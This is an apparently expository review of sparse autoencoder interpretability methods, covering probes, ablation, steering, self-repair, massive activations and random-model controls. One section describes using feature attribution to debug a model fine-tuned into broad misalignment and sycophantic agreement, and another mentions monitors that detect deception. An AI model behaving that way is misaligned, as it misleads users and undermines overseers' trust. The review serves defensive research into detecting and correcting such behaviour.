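Ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating other units. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In the CIFAR-10 network, ablating more selective units therefore tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

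Performance over all classes can understate the importance of a selective unit, because a unit that is essential for recognising cats but irrelevant to everything else can change only a small part of the total. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A unit that responds only to fur would have a low class-selectivity score, since many animals have fur. Their result is a reason not to assume that a unit with a clean response is important, but it doesn't show how important clean SAE features are.

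Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested SAE features directly in a small study of one model. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used w · d, where w is the weight vector of an existing truth probe and d is the feature's decoder direction. This product is the amount by which one unit of the feature's activation changes the probe's score. The second ranking used gradients to measure how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would have given fewer than one.

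Ablating 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random sets changed 1%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's output. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%. It is also unsurprising that features chosen partly for their gradients affect the answer.

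The more useful comparison is between two ways of choosing features from the probe alone: the features with the largest w · d changed 6.1% of answers, while a selection that also accounted for how strongly features fire changed 17.6%. As in Haufe and colleagues' example, the weights are hard to interpret without the statistics of the data. But these changes didn't make the model more honest. In one test, ablating shared features turned "True" into "False" 86 times and the reverse only 4 times, regardless of the correct answer.

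Two models can have nearly identical probe scores but respond quite differently to interventions. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were almost perfect at every layer of two models. Intervening on one direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but intervening on one or 16 directions had no reliable effect in BAGEL. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Qwen3 14B. The model's activity often revealed a word's broader category, but the directions involved only weakly controlled its predictions.

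### Present, usable and used

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long disagreed about when an internal state counts as representing something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates several properties that people often conflate: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it.

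A model doesn't necessarily use a concept that can be decoded from its features. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to decode from the brain of a rat looking for food there, but irrelevant to its route. Even information that is both relevant and easy to decode can have no effect on what the system does. Conversely, the signals leaving the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can't extract it until the brain has reorganised it.

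A successful linear probe shows that information is present and that a linear decoder could use it. This is a reasonable test of whether a transformer could use the information, because attention components and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the weights those components actually have may not pick up the direction that the probe found. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, or at least a comparison with behaviour. For instance, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, and reports that models can encode which of two things causes the other without expressing it in their answers.

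Baker and colleagues don't treat the model's use of a feature as the only standard, and some purposes don't require it. A monitor could detect deception from information that the model ignores, much as one can judge people's excitement from their heart rate. But an engineer who wants to explain why the model lied, or to stop it from lying by changing a feature, needs evidence that the model uses that feature. Even evidence of use may not settle what the feature represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still debate what its activity represents.

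### One feature or a group?

Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes generally improved as they used more features. But the extra features may only be cancelling noise, like channel 2 above, or detecting something that happens to accompany the concept in the dataset, so the improvement alone doesn't make the larger group the right thing to describe.

A group of features is a better choice when each one covers only part of the concept. In the earlier example of absorption, the mathematics feature stays at zero on algebra, so "mathematics" describes the mathematics and algebra features together better than either one alone. The monkey's arm movement is a different case, where only the cells' combined activity gives the direction precisely.

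Redundancy is another reason to study features together. Suppose two features, a and b, both have an activation of 1 on legal text, and a later part of the model computes max(a, b). Ablating either one alone leaves the result at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

Researchers can check a proposed group by ablating the whole group at once and comparing the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. They should also check whether every member belongs. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the effect of ablating shared features grew until the set contained about 96 of them, then shrank because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Researchers should also test the group on passages they didn't use to choose it, because with a million features available, it is easy to find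 a hundred that separate a few hundred passages by luck.

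## How does what a feature does differ from what makes it fire?

An ablation can show that a model uses a feature without showing what the feature does, and the inputs that activate the feature may not show this either. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

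What makes a feature fire can differ from what it does because an SAE learns a separate direction for each. The encoder direction determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds. Together, the two directions must reconstruct the model's activity, but that activity includes preparation for the next word as well as information about the current one. A feature could therefore fire on "United" and promote "States".

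### Vocabulary projection, ablation and steering

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the more likely the token is to come next. Vocabulary projection applies this step to a feature's decoder direction d:

s = W_U · Norm(d)

Norm is the model's final normalization. The highest entries in s belong to the tokens the feature directly promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. Computing s takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. However, the calculation skips every layer between the SAE and the output, so it misses anything those layers compute from the feature. It also can't show whether the feature's direct effect is large enough to change a prediction.

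Ablation captures a feature's effects through later layers because it measures the total change in the output. If ablating the feature removes a behaviour, the feature was necessary for that behaviour, at least on the inputs tested. If the output doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant or redundant.

Steering can also reveal effects on inputs where the feature is normally inactive. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on a distribution, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a context. But a feature that can cause a behaviour may not be what normally causes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a direction that makes a model more polite as a "control handle". The direction may combine several concepts, or change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally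 use. To claim that the model represents politeness with this direction, one would also want to see that the effect holds on other kinds of text and that unrelated behaviour doesn't change.

### Descriptions drawn from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared feature descriptions based on top-activating examples with two kinds based on outputs. One used the tokens at the top and bottom of the vocabulary projection. The other, TokenChange, used the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random passages. In each case, GPT-4o mini wrote a short description from the evidence.

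They then tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

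On residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from top examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for TokenChange. Top examples did better on the input test. Giving the describing model both input and output evidence improved results on both tests, typically by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method. Descriptions from top examples therefore contain some information about a feature's effect, but they leave out a good deal that takes little compute to obtain. The output test is fairly noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, and the input test is lenient, since a description passes however small the difference in activation.

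They also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One feature in this last group fires on mentions of notable places, organisations and events, but its vocabulary projection suggests self-reflection and purpose.

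Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had no top examples because they had never fired in the corpus behind a public database. Prompts based on the features' output tokens activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. For most of the features that fired, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. Such prompts are hardly normal text, so some of these features may still never fire in ordinary use.

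### Few features score high on both sides

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature one score for its input and another for its output. Both scores start from the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers greatly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

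(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

In one study of 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. Features in the last third showed the opposite pattern, and those in between scored low on both. Very few features scored high on both.

A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, with "hair" at the top of its vocabulary projection. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Someone who wanted the model to write about hair would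 probably never have found this feature by searching for features that activate on text about hair.

Choosing features with high output scores improved steering. The average number of listed tokens in each generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while removing random features made no difference. This is partly circular, because the same list defines both the score and the measure of success. The AxBench benchmark is a better test because it also grades whether the text is fluent and follows instructions. The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B.

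| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' repeat | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a fine-tuning method | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result. But much of that improvement appeared when they repeated the experiment, before they selected any features, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model that grades the texts is inconsistent. Selecting features multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature per layer, so discarding a feature discards its concept, and the filtered averages cover fewer concepts than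 the unfiltered ones. The output score seems useful for avoiding features that won't steer well, but it is less clear how often it helps someone find a feature for a chosen concept.

### Reading features from the weights

Liu and Deng used only weights to study what makes a feature fire and what it does. They compared its encoder direction with the embeddings of input tokens and projected its decoder direction onto the vocabulary. They called a feature "semantic" if the top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens stood out clearly from the rest.

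In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers responded to a coherent set of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Features that promoted a coherent set of output tokens were nearly absent at the start and made up more than half of the features in the last layer.

In Gemma 2, by contrast, semantic features were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle with either projection. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, whereas Llama uses separate ones. An early Gemma feature that recognises "cold" can therefore appear to promote "cold" in the vocabulary projection, even though it is many layers from the output. Because Arad and colleagues' input score compares activating tokens with the vocabulary projection, it works for early features in Gemma but would probably miss many of them in Llama.

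On average, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three criteria for output tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Lowering the cutoffs to the 25th percentile raised the pass rate to about 50%, and raising them to the 75th lowered it to about 10%. The pattern across layers changed much less, so the results are good evidence about where token-like features occur, but they don't show that a quarter of all features are meaningful.

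To check that the projections predicted real effects, they ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each one with a feature that failed all three criteria, had a decoder direction of similar length and fired on the same token. Ablating the semantic feature had a larger effect on the score of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in a layer was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, and at most 0.13 for the comparison features.

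The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each semantic feature was at its peak in its own most activating passage, while the other feature only had to be active there. Since a feature's contribution is its activation times its decoder direction, matching only the length of the direction doesn't make the contributions equal. The semantic feature was also expected to promote the top token, while the other feature wasn't expected to affect it. Still, the changes are large enough to show that vocabulary projection often identifies a token the feature promotes.

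### Features with no fixed output

A feature can also affect the model without promoting any particular token. Attention compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to determine where that token gets information from. By changing a token's query, a feature can change which tokens it attends to, and by changing the token's key, it can make later tokens attend to it more. Liu and Deng found such features by multiplying decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights. Ablating them changed attention more than ablating comparison features did, by a median factor of at least 43 for queries and 9 for keys. If a feature acts only by directing attention, its vocabulary projection may look like noise, and its effect on the output will depend on what the other tokens contain.

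In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect varies between contexts by ablating the same feature in many prompts for Gemma 2 2B and recording how the scores of next tokens changed. Some features came from a task about which country a city is in. Others came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding where a random sequence of words appeared earlier and copying the word that followed it.

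Few features changed the scores in the same way every time. Features from the copying and rule-following tasks mostly had scattered effects, since a feature that helps with copying should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and another word in the next. The country features had more regular effects, but these usually still varied in several ways. The comparison is uneven because there were only a handful of copying features and thousands of country features. Even so, a feature can be important to a model without being a reliable way to steer it, and averaging its effects over prompts could make a useful feature appear to do nothing.

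### Choosing features by their effect on bad behaviour

These differences matter for finding the features behind an unwanted behaviour. OpenAI researchers had previously looked for features that were more active in a misbehaving model than in a normal one. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead used attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the behaviour.

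They began with a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each pair containing a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. They selected the 100 features whose attribution most favoured the misaligned answers, then steered the model with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. A second case study used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't have.

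In both studies, selecting features by attribution found more that could increase or decrease the bad behaviour than selecting the 100 with the largest activation differences. The features chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect. Attribution needed only the misbehaving model, not a normal one to compare it with. The steering tests used newly generated answers, so they were an independent check on the selection.

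The same feature had the largest effect on both studies' lists. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. GPT-5 described its top-activating examples as long political arguments, but its vocabulary projection included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced provocative and aggressive text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore named it the "provocative" feature. An engineer who had seen only the political passages would have had little reason to suspect that the feature could increase either behavior.

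The calculation does not use the encoder. It measures how far the model's activity extends along the decoder direction, whether or not the feature is active in the SAE. This is suitable for finding directions to steer with, but it is weaker evidence that the feature's own activations caused the original answers.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why no amount of activation data can replace an intervention or a gradient. Suppose two numbers, a and b, are always equal on natural text, and the model's output always equals them too. The output could depend only on a, only on b, or on their average. These three possibilities look identical in data from natural text, but reducing a by 1 while leaving b alone would lower the output by 1, 0 or 0.5 respectively.

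They compared predictions with actual ablations in four combinations of model and SAE. Where an ablation had some effect, gradients correctly predicted whether it would raise or lower the score of the right answer in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes were right in only 17% to 35%. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for features that fired elsewhere, which may partly explain why they did worse than chance.

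### When other components hide an effect

Interventions can also be misleading. Ablating an important part of a model sometimes has surprisingly little effect because later parts appear to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

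One estimate is that final normalization might account for about 30% of self-repair. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation needs no backup component that switches on. They studied neurons and other directions in the weights of four language models that had to judge statements true or false. One or two neurons carried much of the signal for the correct answer. The researchers varied the strength λ of that signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Over this range, the contribution E of a later unit to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

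E = c + γλ

If c = 1 and γ = −3, the unit normally contributes −2, which opposes the correct answer. With the signal gone, it contributes 1. If the main neuron's contribution falls from 5 to 0 at the same time, the total falls only from 3 to 1. The later unit follows the same rule with or without the signal, even though it appears to compensate for the loss.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were "counterweights" with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also did not test SAE features. If their account is right, an ablation correctly measures what the model loses overall, but not how much the component itself contributes.

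Ordinary redundancy can also hide a feature's effect when only that feature is suppressed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the image regions where selected features fired affected a classifier much more than suppressing the features one at a time, which never changed its answer. The evidence seems to have been spread over several features and parts of the image. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that a language model can play, avoided ablation partly because the model could recover the same information from other tokens. Steering adds a signal, so it doesn't require removing every copy.

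### Unnatural activation levels

Steering avoids the redundancy problem but can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to make models refuse requests more often and discarded about 24% of the steered outputs at one layer as too short, repetitive or incoherent.

Steering one feature can also affect others, because decoder directions overlap. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also moves the activity 5 units along the other. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours generally needed less steering to increase refusals, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and weaker correlations in Llama. The neighbours may therefore cause some of the effect that researchers attribute to the chosen feature, although Khan and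 colleagues did not measure side effects.

Even when steering improves a model's answers, it may not work as intended. *MoRFI* (2026) tried to reverse a change that training had made in a model's features. The most effective steering strengths pushed the features well past their original levels, so the improved model matched neither its state before that training nor its state after it. Perhaps later layers correct for imprecise interventions.

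Researchers can check how unusual their interventions are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models express confidence in their answers, compared altered activity with the normal variation between prompts. The altered vectors had almost the same direction as the originals, and their lengths were within the normal range. Intervening at the next token disturbed the activity about as much but had a markedly different effect on confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the results. Ablating a sparse feature has a small advantage because it sets the feature to zero, which is its value on most tokens. But zero may be unnatural in a passage where the feature would normally fire strongly.

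### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the model's activity perfectly, and a careless ablation can include this error in a feature's measured effect. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.00 normally, 3.20 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activity, and 3.25 when one feature is also removed from the reconstruction. Comparing 3.25 with 3.00 would give the feature an effect of 0.25, but removing it adds only 0.05.

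Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the reconstruction with and without the feature. Guo and colleagues keep the original activity, including everything the SAE missed, and change only the feature's contribution. This is closer to how the model normally runs, but the missed part may still contain some of the concept, so the model could still use it after the ablation. Using the reconstruction as the baseline removes that information, but it also gives the later layers degraded activity even before the ablation. If the two methods disagree about a feature, its importance probably depends on something the SAE failed to capture.

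### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) describes a problem that neither baseline solves. Many transformers produce a few enormous values at certain tokens, much like the unusually long patch vectors in vision models. These values can be so large that most of the variation in a layer's activity, up to 99.9%, lies along a single direction. An SAE has to rebuild this direction accurately, but it can do so with many different sets of features.

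Let v be the dominant direction and u another direction at right angles to it, both of length one. Suppose the activity is 10v. An SAE could rebuild it with one feature that points along v, or with two features that contribute

5v + 5u

5v − 5u

The u parts cancel, and the sum is 10v. But ablating the first feature leaves 5v − 5u, so the model receives a large −u component that was never in its activity. The resulting damage makes the feature look extremely important, although it only canceled part of another feature. An SAE trained from a different random start could use a different direction instead of u.

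Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real models. They ranked SAE features by how much ablating each one increased the model's loss, then looked for similar features in SAEs trained from other starting weights. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the four models tested, removing only the part of a top feature's contribution outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the average damage, as the cancellation account predicts.

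The same direction can make an SAE look much more accurate than it is. For Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in the activity but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

One fairly simple remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another SAE from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Another, for an existing SAE, is to exclude the few features that partly align with the dominant direction, which gave similar results. In GPT-2, excluding them reduced the average effect of ablating a top-50 feature from 0.097 to 0.013, so these few features had accounted for most of the original top 50's apparent importance.

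This problem was common with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs but absent from ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on large activations, because that penalty is lower for one feature along v than for several that partly cancel. It also didn't appear in Gemma 2, where about nine in ten of the top features recurred. That is reassuring for the results from Gur-Arieh, Arad, and Liu and Deng, who all relied heavily on Gemma 2. In other models, a researcher who ranks features by ablation should first check whether the top ones are only rebuilding the dominant direction.

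## Would meaningless features pass the same tests?

An SAE produces a dictionary of features whatever data it is trained on, and a language model can usually describe each one. High scores for those descriptions are evidence of learned structure only if features that couldn't reflect such structure score lower. Checking this requires running the same analysis on a random control, which can be random directions, a random dictionary or an untrained model.

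In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Such a correction is enough for the salmon but not for a neural network, because even a network with random weights responds systematically to its input and can produce results far better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a trained network with several alternatives, such as one with random weights throughout, one with a single randomized block, or a partly trained version. Each comparison tests something different. The random directions in BERT and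 the randomized networks used to test heatmaps, both described earlier, are controls of this kind.

### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. Some of these models had the weights from before training began. In others, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced each trained weight matrix, and some of these models kept the trained token embeddings. For comparison, they also took the trained model and gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

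They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the version with constantly changing embeddings were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

In a model with random weights, the word "cat" has a random embedding, but it is the same one wherever the word occurs. The layers add other things to the residual stream, but part of the vector at "cat" is the same every time. An SAE can learn a feature for that part, and "the word cat" will accurately describe when it fires. Giving each occurrence a new random embedding removes this regularity.

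Random layers can also preserve structure that involves more than single words. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still look for them. In small experiments, random networks with ReLUs even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these mechanisms matters most in language models.

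So a description of a random model's feature can be accurate about when the feature activates, but the description's score doesn't show that the model learned the concept.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Their measure, entropy, is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, but the random models' features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A description that covers many different wordings is therefore better evidence of learning than one like "the word cat". But high entropy alone doesn't show learning, because entropy was also high when the embeddings kept changing.

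The result may not hold for every model or method. Heap and colleagues mention earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of chess models, in which trained models did clearly better than random ones. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, several interpretability researchers accepted the new results but thought the method of generating descriptions partly explained them.

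### Recovering 3,200 known features

A low score for random features still wouldn't prove that an SAE finds the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features from synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding about 20 of them, each scaled by a random strength. They trained four kinds of SAE, all with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, and counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

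When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, which chooses the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately, found 3 out of 3,200.

In a more realistic version, some features were active in one sample in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

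Counting features makes this second result look worse than it is. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that misses the rest can still describe most of what happens on a typical input. But rare features may be the ones a safety researcher cares about. Frequency also doesn't make the failures in the simpler version less serious, and TopK's success there shows that the problem was solvable.

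Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't recommend TopK on that basis, because its advantage disappeared in their tests on real language models.

### Dictionaries held close to random values

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different control for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained versions with either the decoder or the encoder frozen at its random starting values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The rest of each SAE trained as usual.

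They report that these SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The editing test replaces some feature activations at a word such as "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

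The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

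"Nearly matched" is a fair description of only some of these results, and no single version does as well as the trained SAE on every test. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 13 points below the trained SAE at probing with five features. Across all the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

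The editing results outside this layer are hard to use. In Llama, one of the frozen SAEs explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change none of the intended facts and preserve all the others. Scores near 0.5 are therefore very weak evidence about either SAE.

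### How much could the frozen SAEs learn?

The frozen SAEs were only partly random, so their performance does not show that trained features are meaningless.

Take the soft-frozen decoder. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and u a meaningful direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The feature can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This vector has length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and satisfies the constraint exactly. Its cosine similarity with u is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore align much more closely with a meaningful direction than a random feature would.

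Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a near-perfect match by luck, but not a useful partial match at 0.6. They also tried stricter limits. The second column below shows the highest similarity a feature could reach with a direction perpendicular to its starting direction.

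| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to u | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The scores fall surprisingly little, which supports the criticism that they are insensitive to the exact directions. But even at the strictest setting, 0.31 is far above chance.

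Freezing the decoder completely has a different problem, because descriptions and probes use only a feature's activations, which the encoder computes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE so that each feature had the wrong one. The description score stayed at 0.790 and the probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, while the editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A frozen decoder can still influence what the encoder learns during training, but good descriptions from an SAE with a frozen decoder may mean only that its encoder learned something.

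The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for descriptions, and the difference was large. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing would give 0.5. This version could still learn when each feature should fire, because its thresholds were free to change.

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Korznikov and colleagues. The closest is a control by Chanin, who tested an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. It did worse than the trained SAE on all six benchmarks in the study, so the benchmarks can be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one. The random SAE scored 0.694 against the trained one's 0.790 for descriptions, 0.744 against 0.858 for probing with five features, and 0.291 against 0.697 for editing.

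But the random SAE also scored high on probing, at 0.744 compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. If guessing gives 0.5, random weights achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing (0.244 out of 0.358). With thousands of features to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept. Without a control, a score of 0.744 could easily make random features look moderately good.

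The frozen SAEs are therefore good evidence that high scores are easy to get, but much weaker evidence that trained features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Would a second SAE find the same features?

Another check is to retrain the SAE from different random starting weights. A feature that reflects something definite in the model's activity should reappear.

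Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the two SAEs' features to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

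Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. TopK SAEs depended more on their starting weights than ReLU SAEs did, which is somewhat at odds with TopK's success with the 3,200 artificial features.

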